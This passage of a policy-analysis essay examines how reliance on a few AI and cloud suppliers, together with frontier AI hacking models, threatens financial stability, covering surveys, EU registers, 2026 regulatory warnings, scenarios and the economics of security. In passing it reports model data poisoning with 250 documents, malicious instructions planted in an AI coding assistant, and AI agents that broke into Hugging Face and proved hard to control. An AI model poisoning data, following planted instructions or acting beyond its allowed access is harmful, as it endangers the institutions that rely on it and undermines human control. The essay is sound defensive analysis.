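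The three largest cloud and computing companies accounted for 79 per cent of the relationships that firms reported with such companies, and the three largest suppliers of AI models accounted for 54 per cent of those with model suppliers. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) gave corresponding figures of 73 and 44 per cent, and 33 per cent for the three largest data suppliers. These percentages count all relationships equally, regardless of importance. A bank that rents one model to draft emails and another to block fraud has two relationships, but losing the second would do far more harm.

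Worldwide figures are similar. In the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report*, 76 per cent of industry respondents used OpenAI, 57 per cent Google and 35 per cent Anthropic. These add up to 168 per cent, so at least a third of respondents must have used two or more of the three. Those respondents did not necessarily have a backup. A bank might use OpenAI's model in its call centre and Anthropic's for programming, and be unable to switch either job to the other model.

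The European Systemic Risk Board reported in July that only one of the leading AI providers used by the EU's financial sector, the French company Mistral, has its headquarters in the EU. A decision in Washington or Beijing could therefore affect banks in every member state on the same day. The nearest equivalent for the United States is Baker and Lee's index of technology suppliers, which Microsoft dominates. That index covers technology in general, so it cannot be compared directly with the British figures for AI.

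### What firms fear and what they know

British firms in the survey ranked AI-amplified cyberattacks as the greatest risk to the financial system from widespread AI. Fifty-seven per cent rated the current risk high or severe, and 80 per cent expected it to be high or severe within one to three years. For dependence on critical outside suppliers, the figures were 40 and 63 per cent. Firms had also ranked these two risks first and second in 2024, according to Linklaters' *AI in financial services survey results shine light on third party risks*, so the ranking predates the AI models that prompted the official warnings of 2026.

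Firms know more than outsiders about their own defences, but little more about how failures spread between institutions. The deadline for responses was the end of July, less than four months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and many firms will have had the same news in mind. The rankings are good evidence of what firms are preparing for, but weak evidence of how likely those events are.

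In the survey, 77 per cent of respondents reported deep technical knowledge of the AI systems they had built themselves, but only 24 per cent reported it for systems they had bought. For important systems from outside suppliers, 81 per cent relied on the supplier's assurances and the contract. A firm cannot report a dependence that its suppliers have not disclosed, so the largest providers' true shares could be higher than the survey suggests.

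The contract may not stop the supplier from changing the model. Members of the Bank of England's AI consortium said in February that firms often have limited control over suppliers' updates, which can come at short notice. The consortium is working with an industry group on ways to trace the AI supply chain through data, models, cloud services and hardware.

### The EU's register of contracts

A mandatory register can cover firms that would not answer a voluntary survey. Under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, banks, insurers and most other financial firms must record all their contracts for technology services. For each contract, the firm names the supplier, the type of service and the business function the service supports. If that function is critical, the firm must also record how hard the supplier would be to replace, whether an exit plan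 exists and whether the firm has identified an alternative.

Because firms identify their suppliers by standard codes, supervisors can combine thousands of registers and count how many banks rely on the same company. If 40 banks each list the same small supplier of payment software, a supervisor can see the overlap, but no bank can see it from its own register. Shelby similarly argues that firms cannot see a shared dependence on AI models from their own position or reduce it through their own controls.

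The register becomes less complete further down the chain. Suppose a bank buys fraud software from company A, which rents a model from company B, which runs it on company C's cloud. The bank has a contract only with A. It must list B and C if they underpin a service that supports a critical function and if their failure would harm that service. To do so, it has to find out from A who they are and judge how much they matter. If the bank classifies the function as not critical, it doesn't have to list B and C. If A switches to another model, the bank's entry stays wrong until A tells the bank and somebody updates it.

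AI is also hard to find in the register. The list of service types the EU adopted in 2024 includes software licences, data analysis and several kinds of cloud service, but has no separate entry for AI. A supervisor could search for OpenAI by name, but would miss a bank that uses OpenAI's models only through another company's product. The European Systemic Risk Board wants institutions to know where they use AI, including inside other companies' products, but the register gives them only part of that information.

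### An index of concentration

Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of the suppliers' percentage shares. Suppose three AI providers serve 50, 30 and 20 per cent of banks, and each bank uses only one. The index is

50² + 30² + 20² = 2,500 + 900 + 400 = 3,800

The score reaches its maximum of 10,000 when one provider has the whole market. Dividing the score by 10,000 gives the chance that two banks picked at random share a provider, which is 38 per cent here.

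If all three providers run on the same cloud, one company has 100 per cent of the cloud layer, and the index there is 100² = 10,000. A supervisor whose survey asks only for the name of the AI provider would calculate an index of 3,800, and the banks would look moderately diversified even though they all depend on one cloud company, whichever AI provider they chose. If the smallest provider moves to a different cloud, the index at the cloud layer falls to 80² + 20² = 6,800.

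The combined share of the top three providers in the British survey is enough to calculate the lowest possible score on the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, a standard measure of market concentration. The minimum is 79² / 3, or about 2,080, for cloud relationships and 54² / 3, or 972, for AI models. The true scores will be higher unless the top three are equal in size and all the others are tiny. US competition authorities call a market highly concentrated above 1,800, so cloud services exceed that threshold however the shares are divided, while AI models may or may not.

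The index doesn't measure what banks use a service for. If every bank bought its canteen-menu software from one company, that market would score 10,000 but pose no risk to the financial system. An October 2025 Financial Stability Board report on how authorities could monitor AI in finance treats concentration as one of several things to track. Authorities would also need to know how critical an AI service is to the firms that use it and how easily those firms could replace it. The report found that most authorities were at an early stage of this monitoring, and that different definitions of AI made it hard to compare figures across countries.

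### How quickly a bank could switch

Replacing an AI model can take a bank anywhere from an hour to several months, depending mostly on what it did beforehand. Connecting a program to another company's model is often quick. The bank then has to rewrite its instructions to the model, because wording that works well with one model may work badly with another. It must also test the new model on past cases, get approval from the staff who control model risk, and agree on a contract that covers customers' data.

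Suppose a bank uses a rented model to check new customers' documents and has set a limit of two days without the service. If switching to another model takes a week of rewriting, two weeks of testing and a week for approval, the bank will exceed its limit by almost four weeks, even if it already has a contract with a second supplier. If it did this work last year and has repeated the tests since, it could switch within the hour. Mondaq's *Frontier AI And Cyber Resilience* (2026) describes one way to prepare for a switch in AI tools used for cyber defence, which is to put a layer of software between the bank's systems and the model so that it is easier to substitute another.

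Few firms seem to have prepared this thoroughly. Lewis Silkin reports that respondents to the British survey classed many of their cloud relationships as highly critical and hard to replace, but only a minority had tested their exit plans. The FCA now expects firms to keep fallback options and understand their reliance on any single model, according to The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026).

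A second supplier that can serve one bank may not be able to serve all of them at once. If the provider with half the market in the earlier example fails, the other two would have to double their output to replace it. With 20 per cent spare capacity, they could take on only a fifth of the displaced work. In February, members of the Bank of England's consortium raised a similar concern that concentrated computing capacity and expertise could limit firms' ability to respond when a widely used AI service fails. A bank's exit plan can therefore pass every test the bank runs alone and still fail when other banks switch at the same time, unless the second supplier has reserved capacity for that bank.

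An open-weight model avoids some of these problems. Once a bank has downloaded one, no supplier or foreign government can switch it off. Hugging Face switched to one in July when commercial models blocked its requests. For routine work, such as reading documents or sorting customers' messages, a model some months behind the best is probably good enough. The lag matters more if the bank needs the model to find flaws before attackers do.

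However, the model is only a file, and to run it a bank needs trained staff and specialised computers outside the cloud that hosts its main model. Buying hardware that stands idle most of the year is expensive, and few small banks are likely to do it. For them, the more realistic fallback for many tasks may be an older program, a simple set of rules or a person, if the volume of work is small enough.

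### Uses that go unrecorded

A bank may acquire much of its AI without deciding to buy it. A supplier of customer-record software could add an AI assistant in a routine update. The bank's contract would stay the same, its register would still show a software licence, and the employee who fills in the survey might not count the assistant as an AI system. In 2025, thieves reached data at hundreds of organisations through Salesloft's Drift, which a firm could easily list as sales software.

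Staff also use AI without permission. An analyst who pastes a confidential loan file into a free chatbot creates no contract and has good reason not to mention it. Nearly all respondents to the full British survey (94 per cent) had firm-wide AI policies, but a policy that forbids unapproved chatbots is not evidence that staff obey it. DIGIT reports that only about half of respondents tested their systems for data leaks.

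AI inside other companies' software is probably a more serious gap for financial stability than unapproved chatbots, because it can end up in programs that approve or send payments. Unapproved chatbots are more likely to leak secrets than to stop a payment. They are also difficult to count, because a bank's network records can show traffic to well-known AI services but not AI use on employees' own phones.

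## Official warnings, scenarios and crisis exercises

Surveys and registers leave so many gaps that officials have to judge much of the risk for themselves. Their judgement deserves some weight, because supervisors inspect banks and see incident reports that never become public. But they also have a reason to err towards alarm, since missing a crisis hurts a regulator more than warning of one that never comes. Readers can assess the warnings of 2026 by looking at what officials had learned between one warning and the next.

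### From "elevated" to "severe"

On 24 March 2026, the General Board of the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB) judged the risk of a cyberattack on critical infrastructure to be "elevated". It attributed this to geopolitical tensions during a war in the Middle East and did not mention AI (ESRB, *Outcomes of the 61st General Board meeting*, 2026).

In April, Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. US officials called an emergency meeting with senior bank executives, and Kristalina Georgieva, the IMF's managing director, said that "we can't protect the international monetary system against massive cyber risks". *Finance leaders in Washington issue stark warning on AI cyber threats* (Capacity, 2026) attributes her remark to the model's limited release. The IMF was therefore reacting largely to one company's account of its own model, although the AI Security Institute's tests that month supported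 part of that account. The article's only statistic on attacks is that those on energy utilities had tripled in four years, a period mostly before AI models could write working exploits.

On 25 June, the General Board rated systemic cyber risk "severe", according to the ESRB's *Frontier AI models could strain cyber resilience in the financial system* (2026). The rest of the Board's outlook had improved. The ESRB's *Outcomes of the 62nd General Board meeting* (2026) records that negotiators had announced an agreement to end the war and that the Board judged macro-financial risks to have eased. A cyber rating still driven by geopolitical tension would probably have fallen too, so the new AI models seem to be the main reason the rating rose.

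The new data behind the higher rating came mostly from tests of what models could do. The European Systemic Risk Board noted that models from the end of 2025 completed about a third of the AI Security Institute's simulated attack on average, while the latest could complete all of it. This compares an average with a best result. Mythos Preview's own average in April was 69 per cent. Doubling the average within months is still a large improvement, but smaller than the Board's comparison suggests.

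The Board inferred the rest, reasoning that criminals would eventually get similar models, that attacks would then become more frequent and overlap more, and that defenders would adapt more slowly. This is plausible, but the Board cited no case of such a model disrupting a bank and attached no probability to the word "severe".

The European Systemic Risk Board also left some caveats in its analysis out of its formal warning. In the analysis, it wrote that frontier models "are reported to be" able to carry out fully automated attacks, and explained in a footnote that this did not make the whole attack autonomous. In the warning, it stated the ability as a fact and omitted the footnote. But the warning is more cautious in its claim about systemic cyber risk. The analysis describes a structural increase that has already happened, while the warning says that a permanent increase could result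 if many institutions were hit at once.

The Bank of England similarly concluded in July that rapid advances in frontier AI had increased the risks to financial stability from cyberattacks and operational failures. Unlike the ESRB, it did not predict that attackers would gain an advantage over defenders. PYMNTS's *Banking Regulators Warn That AI Could Threaten Financial System* (2026) covered both the Bank's report and the ESRB's warning.

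### Warnings that rest on other warnings

In August, the three EU authorities that supervise banks, insurers and securities markets jointly warned that AI-related disruption could harm the wider economy if it lasted several days or hit several institutions at once. Their statement built on work by the European Commission, the EU's cybersecurity agency and the ESRB, according to Cyprus Mail's *EU watchdogs urge tougher AI cyber risk controls for financial sector* (2026). The three authorities are members of the ESRB, so they were partly citing a warning they had helped to produce.

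Some of these institutions also share leaders. Christine Lagarde is president of the European Central Bank (ECB) and chairs the ESRB. Andrew Bailey is governor of the Bank of England and chairs the Financial Stability Board (FSB). In August, Bailey wrote to the G20's finance ministers and central bank governors that the "most immediate concern" was the potential impact of frontier AI on cyber risk, according to the FSB (2026). In context, he seems to have been ranking cyber risk first among the dangers of frontier AI, not above the heavy borrowing and high share prices that the letter also warned about. The FSB's summary of the letter contains no new data on attacks.

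The number of warnings therefore exaggerates the amount of evidence. The formula used earlier for forecasters with correlated errors gives a rough idea. If seven official bodies were equally good judges and their errors had a correlation of 0.8, they would be worth

7 / (1 + 6 × 0.8) ≈ 1.2

independent judges. Nobody has measured the real correlation, but it is probably high, since all these bodies were reacting to the same few models and many read the same test results.

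Repeating the warning is still useful because each version has a different audience. A warning from the ESRB is addressed to the whole financial system, while the three supervisors wanted theirs to serve as a basis for discussions with individual banks. The agreement also lends the warnings some support, because any of these bodies could have looked at the same evidence and dismissed it.

### What officials knew by November

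The November warnings drew on more events than those in July, when GLM-5.3 did not yet exist and OpenAI had not disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. On 26 November, the Bank of England wrote that cyber and operational risks had become a more prominent threat to financial stability, citing better AI agents and open-weight models, and recent incidents that showed how hard agents are to control. None of these events had stopped a bank's payments, so the Bank still had to infer what they meant for banks.

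The ESRB's General Board met on the same day and named cyber risk as the greatest systemic threat to the EU's financial system, according to newmoney's *ESRB*. The board cited serious thefts inside and outside the EU, and wanted the financial sector to prepare for the possibility that AI will weaken today's cryptography. Anthropic and OpenAI announced their cryptographic findings nine days later, which made that concern look well founded.

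Debater's *ESRB* reports that the General Board lowered its assessment of macroeconomic and credit risks at the same meeting, while raising its assessment of the risk from government debt. Cyber risk may therefore rank first partly because other risks fell, which makes the ranking weaker evidence than it first appears that cyber risk has increased further since June.

Walker (2026) reported in *ECB finds cyber and ICT weaknesses at most EU banks* that the ECB's latest annual review had found deficiencies in the defences of 92 per cent of lenders and that nearly three-quarters had received poor scores. The poor scores are more worrying, because almost any thorough inspection will find something to fix. These figures measure the banks' exposure to attacks with or without AI. The ECB had also told large banks to submit plans for dealing with AI-driven attacks by the end of October, so its officials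 may have known more than they published.

Figures on the number of attacks are harder to interpret. Christodoulos Patsalides, governor of the Central Bank of Cyprus, cited about 800 publicly disclosed attacks worldwide in 2025 that had a political dimension or targeted critical infrastructure, twice as many as in 2022. In the euro area, the number rose sixfold to almost 200, according to Cyprus Mail's *Banks face growing cyber risks as AI and financial links raise concerns* (2026), which implies a rise of only about 60 per cent in the rest of the world. Attackers may have targeted the euro area more often, or victims there may have become more willing to disclose attacks. The figures stop at 2025, before the models that prompted the 2026 warnings appeared.

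On 3 December, *European regulators warned financial firms face AI cyber crisis* (Clancy, 2026) reported calls for authorities to develop "quick and dirty" answers and act on poor patching by large technology companies. The second demand fits the problem well, because a bank cannot install a patch that its supplier has not written.

### The case for calm

In December 2025, four months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the ESRB's scientific advisers took a broader and less urgent view. *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk*, by Cecchetti, Lumsdaine, Peltonen and Sánchez Serrano, treated AI mainly as something that could amplify existing weaknesses in finance, such as heavy borrowing and dependence on firms without substitutes. Malicious use was one concern among many, alongside the use of similar models and excessive trust in their answers. The proposed remedies were mostly familiar,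 including capital and liquidity requirements and trading halts. The later warnings do not contradict this analysis, but they put much more weight on attacks, which the advisers had no particular reason to single out at the time.

The best data supporting a less alarming view come from the ECB. Malicious actions caused a relatively small share of the major cyber incidents that euro area banks suffered between January 2025 and September 2026, and most of those had little impact, according to CNA's *Outsourcing is a bigger risk than scams for euro zone banks* (2026). About a fifth of incidents began at outside suppliers. Because these data record what happened to banks, they are better evidence of the damage so far than any test of an AI model.

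The data are much weaker evidence about the future. For most of those 21 months, the strongest models for hacking either did not exist or were open only to selected defenders. GLM-5.3, which anyone can download, came out in August, so the data cover at most two months in which ordinary criminals could have used it. A rare attack that hit forty banks could also be absent from a record this short. The data did not greatly reassure the ECB, which warned in the same publication that AI could favour attackers by making attacks cheaper, while banks have unequal access to advanced models, as EconoTimes' *ECB says AI could give cyberattackers an advantage over banks* (2026) reports. The ECB also wanted customers to hold enough cash to get by if their bank stopped working.

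Officials agree that banks are financially strong. In the ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026), vice-president Boris Vujčić described euro area banks as strongly placed to absorb shocks because they have ample cash, spare capital and good profits. The Bank of England said much the same of British banks in July, citing stress tests in which they survived a severe rise in energy prices and the recession that followed.

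Those strengths help most with the third condition for a systemic event, in which funding, markets or confidence amplify the damage. Plenty of cash lets a bank keep paying others when money due to it fails to arrive, and plenty of capital lets it take a loss without frightening its lenders. Neither helps much with the second condition, restoring the service in time. A bank with £30 billion of capital can afford to rebuild a corrupted database but may still need a week to do it. An energy-price test does not measure that recovery time, because the bank's computers keep working throughout the scenario.

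Banks have also been cautious with AI so far. Lagarde said in September that most current uses involve limited autonomy, although agents were beginning to take on more discretion in areas such as trading strategies (The Brussels Times' *Europe's banks bet on AI, but regulators warn of mounting risks* (2026)). This limited autonomy reduces the damage a bank's own agents could do, but it does not stop attacks by an outsider's agents.

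### Three scenarios for the EU

The ESRB published three fictional scenarios with its July analysis and stressed that they do not indicate how likely such events are. They are therefore best read as arguments about what would have to go wrong.

In the mildest scenario, criminals use AI to rob small banks, investment firms and companies that hold cryptocurrency. Several crypto companies go bankrupt, but most of the banks suffer only minor losses and the authorities have to take over just one. The wider harm comes from the shift of deposits to large banks described earlier, so the scenario depends on companies and other large depositors leaving banks that have lost little or nothing, only because those banks resemble the victims. Whether this harms the real economy depends on whether the large banks then lend to the small banks' borrowers.

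In the espionage scenario, only a few governments have the best models. Within three months, their spies gain lasting access to most large EU banks and financial authorities. The banks notice anomalies but dismiss them as noise. The scenario depends on intruders staying hidden in dozens of well-guarded institutions at once, even though one discovery could alert all the others. The economic damage also requires these governments to pass what the spies learn to their own banks and companies, which use it to win business from European rivals. Payments work normally throughout. This would be a serious loss for Europe, but not a systemic event in the usual sense unless the spies later used their access to disrupt something.

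The third scenario is much closer to the crisis that officials fear. A hostile state uses a frontier model to get into payment, clearing and settlement systems, and prepares a disinformation campaign to go with the attack. Fearing discovery, it strikes early with whatever access it has. It also leaks the model, so that criminals and activists join in. The damage is severe because the ESRB assumes at the outset that the payment and settlement systems' backup arrangements cannot cope with simultaneous attacks. If the backups worked by the evening, the outcome might look more like the euro area's settlement failure of February 2025, with late wages and no crisis. The attacker's haste makes the assumption harder to accept, because an early attack would probably reach fewer systems.

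All three scenarios assume that EU institutions have no access to models comparable to the attackers'. That was reasonable in early summer, when Anthropic withdrew its latest models from all customers. It became less realistic in August, when any European bank could download GLM-5.3, a free model with strong hacking capabilities. Criminals could download it too, which made those in the first scenario more realistic. A government with an unreleased model would keep a lead over both banks and criminals.

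The third scenario also assumes that institutions have no shared system for reporting signs of an AI-driven attack. The EU has a framework for financial authorities to exchange information in a major cross-border cyber incident, and the ESRB calls it valuable. But it connects authorities with each other, while a bank under attack would need to warn other banks within minutes.

### Tests of recovery

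The largest official test of how banks would recover from a cyberattack is the ECB's 2024 cyber resilience stress test, which covered 109 banks. In the scenario, every preventive measure had failed and an attack had damaged the databases of each bank's core systems. All the banks answered questions and supplied documents about how they would respond. Twenty-eight of them also had to carry out a real recovery test, and supervisors visited them.

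The ECB's exercise sensibly started after the break-in, because it does not matter for recovery whether a person or an AI model got in. The ECB found that banks had response and recovery plans but needed to improve them. It told banks to make sure they could meet their own recovery targets, properly assess their dependence on critical technology suppliers, and improve their estimates of what an attack would cost them. It did not publish results for individual banks, so outsiders cannot tell how many would have missed their targets or by how long.

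A test can also change how banks behave. Esposito (2026) summarises a paper that uses confidential data on the same 109 banks from 2019 to 2024 to examine whether supervisory pressure can correct underinvestment in cybersecurity. If it can, the 2024 results may make banks look weaker than they are now.

The test's main limitation for systemic risk is that each of the 109 banks responded only to damage to its own database, and none had to account for simultaneous damage at the others. A bank might plan to restore its payment records within a day by comparing them with the records of the banks it pays. If 30 of those banks are also rebuilding their records, it can't rely on them for the comparison, and its one-day estimate no longer holds.

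Other exercises have simulated many institutions failing together. In December 2021, officials from ten countries, the IMF, the World Bank and the Bank for International Settlements took part in Collective Strength, a ten-day simulation led by Israel. The fictional attackers leaked sensitive data, disrupted currency and bond markets and spread false news. The officials discussed responses such as closing banks in several countries at the same time and giving debtors extra time to repay. In April 2024, more than 20 financial authorities from the G7 countries rehearsed their response to a large cyberattack on market infrastructures and other financial institutions in all seven countries.

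These exercises resemble the feared event much more closely, but they mainly test whether officials know whom to call and what to decide. Nobody has to restore a real database, and the organisers decide in advance how far the damage spreads. An exercise would test the second condition much better if 30 banks restored real copies of their systems at the same time, while competing for the same specialists and checking each other's records. None of the three exercises did this. In its June warning, the ESRB said only that it would consider whether testing frameworks needed to reflect the new models.

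### One insurer's estimate

In October 2023, the London insurance market Lloyd's and the Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies estimated that a cyberattack on a major payments system could cost the world economy $3.5 trillion in lost output over five years, including about $1.1 trillion in the United States. Lost output is a much broader measure than stolen money, repair costs or insurance claims.

The $3.5 trillion figure is a weighted average of three versions of the attack, which would cost between $2.2 trillion and $16 trillion. Because the average is so close to the bottom of the range, the most extreme version can have at most about 9 per cent of the weight. Spread over five years, $3.5 trillion is well under 1 per cent of the world's output, so even this attack would cost less than a severe global recession.

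The estimate assumes that the attack succeeds and that the disruption spreads widely through global business, which are the points most in doubt. If payments resumed the same evening, as they did after the Bank of England's payment system failed in August 2023, the cost would be a tiny fraction of the estimate. Lloyd's also has a commercial interest in the subject because its members sell cyber insurance. The scenario dates from 2023, so it does not account for the AI models behind the recent warnings, which would mainly change how likely such an attack is to succeed.

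## The argument for treating AI security as infrastructure

A bank mainly considers its own losses when deciding how much to spend on security. If a break-in could also harm other banks, the system as a whole may have too little protection. This is the main reason for treating AI security as infrastructure, meaning something that other institutions depend on and that governments should not leave entirely to each firm.

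*The Invisible Backbone* (2026), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), makes the related claim that AI itself is infrastructure. ARI wants the US President to designate AI as a critical infrastructure sector. It argues that other sectors rely on a handful of AI models, so a flaw in one could spread to everything built on it. ARI adds that AI companies have good commercial reasons to protect their own property, but that this protection doesn't extend beyond the firm.

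Even if AI is vital, its security may not need public support. People depend on supermarkets for food, but supermarkets lock their own doors without a government programme. Anyone arguing that AI security should be treated as infrastructure also has to show that the people who pay for it would buy too little on their own.

To decide whether AI qualifies, ARI borrows four questions from the US cybersecurity agency CISA: whether AI is a coherent sector, whether disrupting it would be debilitating, whether existing rules leave its risks unmanaged, and whether coordination would help. These questions suit a government choosing what to designate. Four simpler tests ask whether something works like infrastructure in the first place, and a city's sewers pass all of them:

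1. Many activities depend on it. Homes, restaurants and hospitals all need working sewers.
2. It is hard to replace. Nobody can quickly build a second set.
3. Its benefits reach people who do not pay for it. Sewers protect visitors from disease too.
4. Its failure spreads. A leak in one district can contaminate another's drinking water.

### Protecting AI systems from attack

Protecting AI systems only partly passes the first test. Many institutions depend on a few developers to keep their models safe, but often for work they could do without. ARI cites a 2024 survey in which 64 per cent of US federal employees used AI at least several times a week, but that figure doesn't show what would stop if the AI failed. In British finance, few firms yet let AI agents send payments.

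AI security passes the second test more clearly, because a customer cannot do the developer's security work. A bank can limit what a rented model is allowed to do, but it cannot guard the computers that store the model or check the text that the model learned from. *Securing Intelligence*, from the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), a US think tank, cites research in which just 250 malicious documents could plant a hidden fault in a language model of any size. A bank that switches developers still depends on another company's security.

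Security also benefits people who don't pay for it. If thieves copied an unreleased model with strong hacking skills, they could use it against banks that had never bought anything from its developer. The developer wants to protect a model that was expensive to build, but it would not bear those banks' losses. Protecting the model helps the banks only until anyone can download a similar one, which has recently taken about six months.

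An incident in July 2025 shows how a failure could spread. An attacker inserted malicious instructions into the official version of Amazon Q Developer, an AI programming assistant with 964,000 installations. According to ARI, the instructions failed to run only because they contained a syntax error.

### Protecting institutions from AI-assisted attack

Protecting institutions involves many tasks, and only some of them, such as fixing flaws in widely used software, pass the tests. One bank's discovery of a flaw can protect every user, but only the maker can fix closed software, and until it does, all the users are exposed at the same time. Andrew Bailey had this kind of danger in mind when he asked firms and technology suppliers in August to prepare for disruption at many firms or in technology they share, as Martin (2026) reported in *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses ‘most immediate concern’*.

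A small bank's backups mostly fail the four tests because they mainly protect the bank and its customers, and the bank can buy them from many suppliers. Identical backups at a national settlement system pass all four, because every bank needs that system and no bank can replace it. What a defence protects therefore matters more than whether it uses AI. The tests support public help for shared software, for warnings between firms, and for the most central institutions, but they give much less reason to subsidise every bank's security budget.

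### Why firms may spend too little

Economists call a cost that falls on others an externality. Suppose an outage at one bank would cost it £10 million and cost the banks waiting for its payments another £30 million. A £2 million improvement would cut the chance of the outage by 10 percentage points. On average, the improvement would save the first bank £1 million, so that bank does not buy it. But it would save all the banks together an average of £4 million, twice its price.

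In *Cyber Risk, Market Failures, and Financial Stability*, Kopp, Kaffenberger and Wilson (2017) apply this reasoning to networks, where each firm's security spending also makes the firms connected to it safer. Some firms then spend less and rely on the others. Similarly, software makers can win a market by releasing a product early, while their customers bear much of the cost of its flaws. Buyers cannot easily tell which product is safe, so they may choose the cheaper one.

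Kashyap and Wetherilt (2019), in *Some Principles for Regulating Cyber Risk*, give four reasons why a bank's interests differ from the public's. A bank has little reason to consider how an attack on it would reduce confidence in other banks. The price of popular software does not reflect the danger of everyone using it. Each bank may plan to call in outside experts, who could all be busy helping others. And a bank that has been attacked may keep quiet to protect its reputation, so others cannot learn from the attack.

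These arguments suggest that firms spend too little, but not by how much. Kopp and colleagues concede that firms invest in cybersecurity, which means they get some benefit from it. Rosenzweig (2018) testified to the US House of Representatives that there was good evidence of a market failure but less on how to correct it.

The economists who make this case don't sell security products, but their institutions could gain influence if it is accepted. Kopp and colleagues wrote for the IMF and concluded that bodies like the IMF were well placed to help. Wetherilt worked at the Bank of England and Kashyap was affiliated with it, and their proposals would give financial regulators more to do.

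### A game with two stable outcomes

Firms can also fail to protect themselves even when they would all be better off if they all did. *Interdependent Security* (Kunreuther and Heal, 2002) explains this with the example of airlines, which could screen their own passengers' bags but had no time to screen bags arriving from other airlines. The bomb that destroyed Pan Am flight 103 in 1988 started in Malta and changed planes twice without anyone inspecting it.

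The same game works for two firms with connected computers. An unprotected firm has a 10 per cent chance of a direct breach (p). A firm also has a 20 per cent chance (q) of catching a breach from an unprotected partner, whether or not it has protected itself. The second figure can be higher because some attackers pass through the partner without harming it. A breach costs 100 (L), and a second one adds nothing. Protection costs 9 (c) and stops only direct breaches. Each firm's expected cost is:

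| | Partner protected | Partner unprotected |
|---|---|---|
| Firm protected | c = 9 | c + qL = 29 |
| Firm unprotected | pL = 10 | pL + (1 − p)qL = 28 |

A firm does better to protect itself if its partner is protected, at a cost of 9 instead of 10, but does better to save its money if its partner is unprotected, at a cost of 28 instead of 29. So whether both firms are protected or both are unprotected, neither gains by changing on its own, even though each pays about three times as much when both are unprotected.

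Protection is worth 10 to a firm whose partner is safe. It is worth only 8 to a firm whose partner is not, because a fifth of the time a breach would arrive through the partner anyway. Both outcomes are stable whenever the cost of protection lies between those two values:

pL(1 − q) < c < pL, or here 8 < 9 < 10

A subsidy of just over 1 brings the cost of protection below 8, and a firm that receives it will protect itself whatever its partner does. Only one of the two firms needs the subsidy. Once that firm is protected, the other saves money by buying protection at full price. The subsidy can then end, because the full price of 9 is still less than 10. *Modeling interdependent risks* (Heal and Kunreuther, 2007) extends this to larger groups and shows that the smallest set of firms that can lead the rest to protect themselves, by doing so first, is also the cheapest set to persuade.

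A fine of just over 1 for unprotected firms has the same effect, and nobody pays it. A mandatory standard works by assuring each firm that its partner will be protected too. Private organizations could also set the standard. Kunreuther and Heal suggest that an airline association could tell its members to refuse bags from airlines that do not screen them, and a payment network could similarly refuse to connect insecure banks.

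A small, temporary subsidy is enough only if protection costs between 8 and 10. If it costs between 10 and 28, both firms would be better off protected, but neither will stay protected without help. At a cost of 15, for example, only a subsidy of more than 7 would ensure that both firms protect themselves, and they would drop the protection when the subsidy ended. The second range is much wider than the first, so lasting rules may be needed more often than a brief subsidy.

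The problem is worse in larger networks. A firm with nine unprotected partners has only a 13 per cent chance (0.8^9) of catching nothing from any of them, so its own protection is worth about 1.3 instead of 10. Even with just one unprotected partner, its protection is worth 8, which is less than the cost of 9. In a group of ten such firms, a single unprotected firm could therefore lead all the others to give up their protection.

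Banks differ from the firms in the game because they can segment their networks and limit what partners can reach. When protection also works against threats from others, the incentives can reverse. Kunreuther and Heal give the example of vaccination, which is least useful to a person when everyone else has had it. Searching shared software for flaws is similar, since a bank can wait for another bank to find the flaw and then install the fix. Somebody has to keep paying for the search, because each bank would go back to waiting when a temporary subsidy ran out.

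Making firms pay for the harm they pass on would also help in theory. An unprotected firm with a protected partner would then face an expected cost of 30, its own 10 plus the partner's 20, and would buy protection at any lower price. But this requires proving where a breach began, which can be hard. Investigators needed months to trace the Pan Am bomb, and security companies still disagree about how many of LiteLLM's apparent victims the attackers had reached through Trivy.

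### Ordinary cybersecurity under a new name

Sceptics can point out that most of the advice on AI attacks is old. Adrian and colleagues, who consider the danger serious, write that many existing defences remain relevant because AI mainly makes attacks faster and more frequent. Shelby notes that British and EU resilience rules already cover AI systems. John Strand, who owns the security company Black Hills Information Security, says attackers do not need frontier models, because open-weight ones can already find flaws and automate attacks (Global Security Mag's *Global watchdog names AI-driven cyberattacks the most immediate threat to financial stability*). He wants financial institutions to concentrate on removing flaws, especially from suppliers' software, which is work that security companies sell.

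The US government has rejected other candidates on similar grounds. In 2024 it declined to make space a separate critical sector because space systems were already part of many other sectors, and declined to add the bioeconomy because its risks were not distinctive enough. ARI argues that AI has distinctive weaknesses, such as poisoned training data and stolen models, and that no regulator is equipped to handle them. The point about weaknesses answers the bioeconomy comparison well. But ARI also describes AI as embedded in defence, energy, finance and software, which is much the same reason officials gave for leaving out space.

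A better reply is that the objection applies only to the word "AI", not to the word "infrastructure". Kunreuther and Heal's game does not involve AI. Even if protecting banks from AI-assisted attacks is ordinary cybersecurity, the shared parts of ordinary cybersecurity can still be infrastructure.

Protecting AI systems does add something new. Shelby observes that the staff who check whether a model is accurate and fair rarely share records with the staff who keep services running. A model could pass every check even if nobody has planned for it becoming unavailable. CFR's *Scaling Intelligence* proposes that US officials list, within six months, the security assumptions that critical systems already rely on, a modest first step that sceptics might also accept.

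### The interests of vendors

Calling a product "infrastructure" makes buying it sound like a duty and may attract public money. American Banker's *The banking industry is not ready for a world of AI-boosted hackers* acknowledges that Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic shared Mythos with selected defenders, "may be a marketing ploy". Anthropic has an obvious interest in persuading banks that its models are dangerous in the wrong hands and that banks need them.

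Ryan McCurdy, a marketing executive at Liquibase, which sells software for controlling changes to databases, told Global Security Mag that banks cannot solve the problem with more staff and manual checks. He said they need to know what has changed in their systems and whether anyone authorised it. In Palo Alto Networks' *When Security Becomes an Afterthought* (2026), the security company's chief executive, Nikesh Arora, complains that technologists treat cybersecurity like insurance, something to pick up along the way.

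A seller's interest in a claim is a good reason to check it, but does not make it false. Academics and public officials made the economic case long before Mythos. Infrastructure status can also be bad for sellers, since governments often limit what water and power companies charge and require them to serve everyone. A vendor who wants the status without such obligations is mostly asking for a subsidy.

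American Banker calls for more defensive AI and objects that only about 50 organisations had access to Mythos while thousands of institutions did not. Although its readers at small banks would gain from cheaper access, the objection is justified if these tools are infrastructure.

### A new single point of failure

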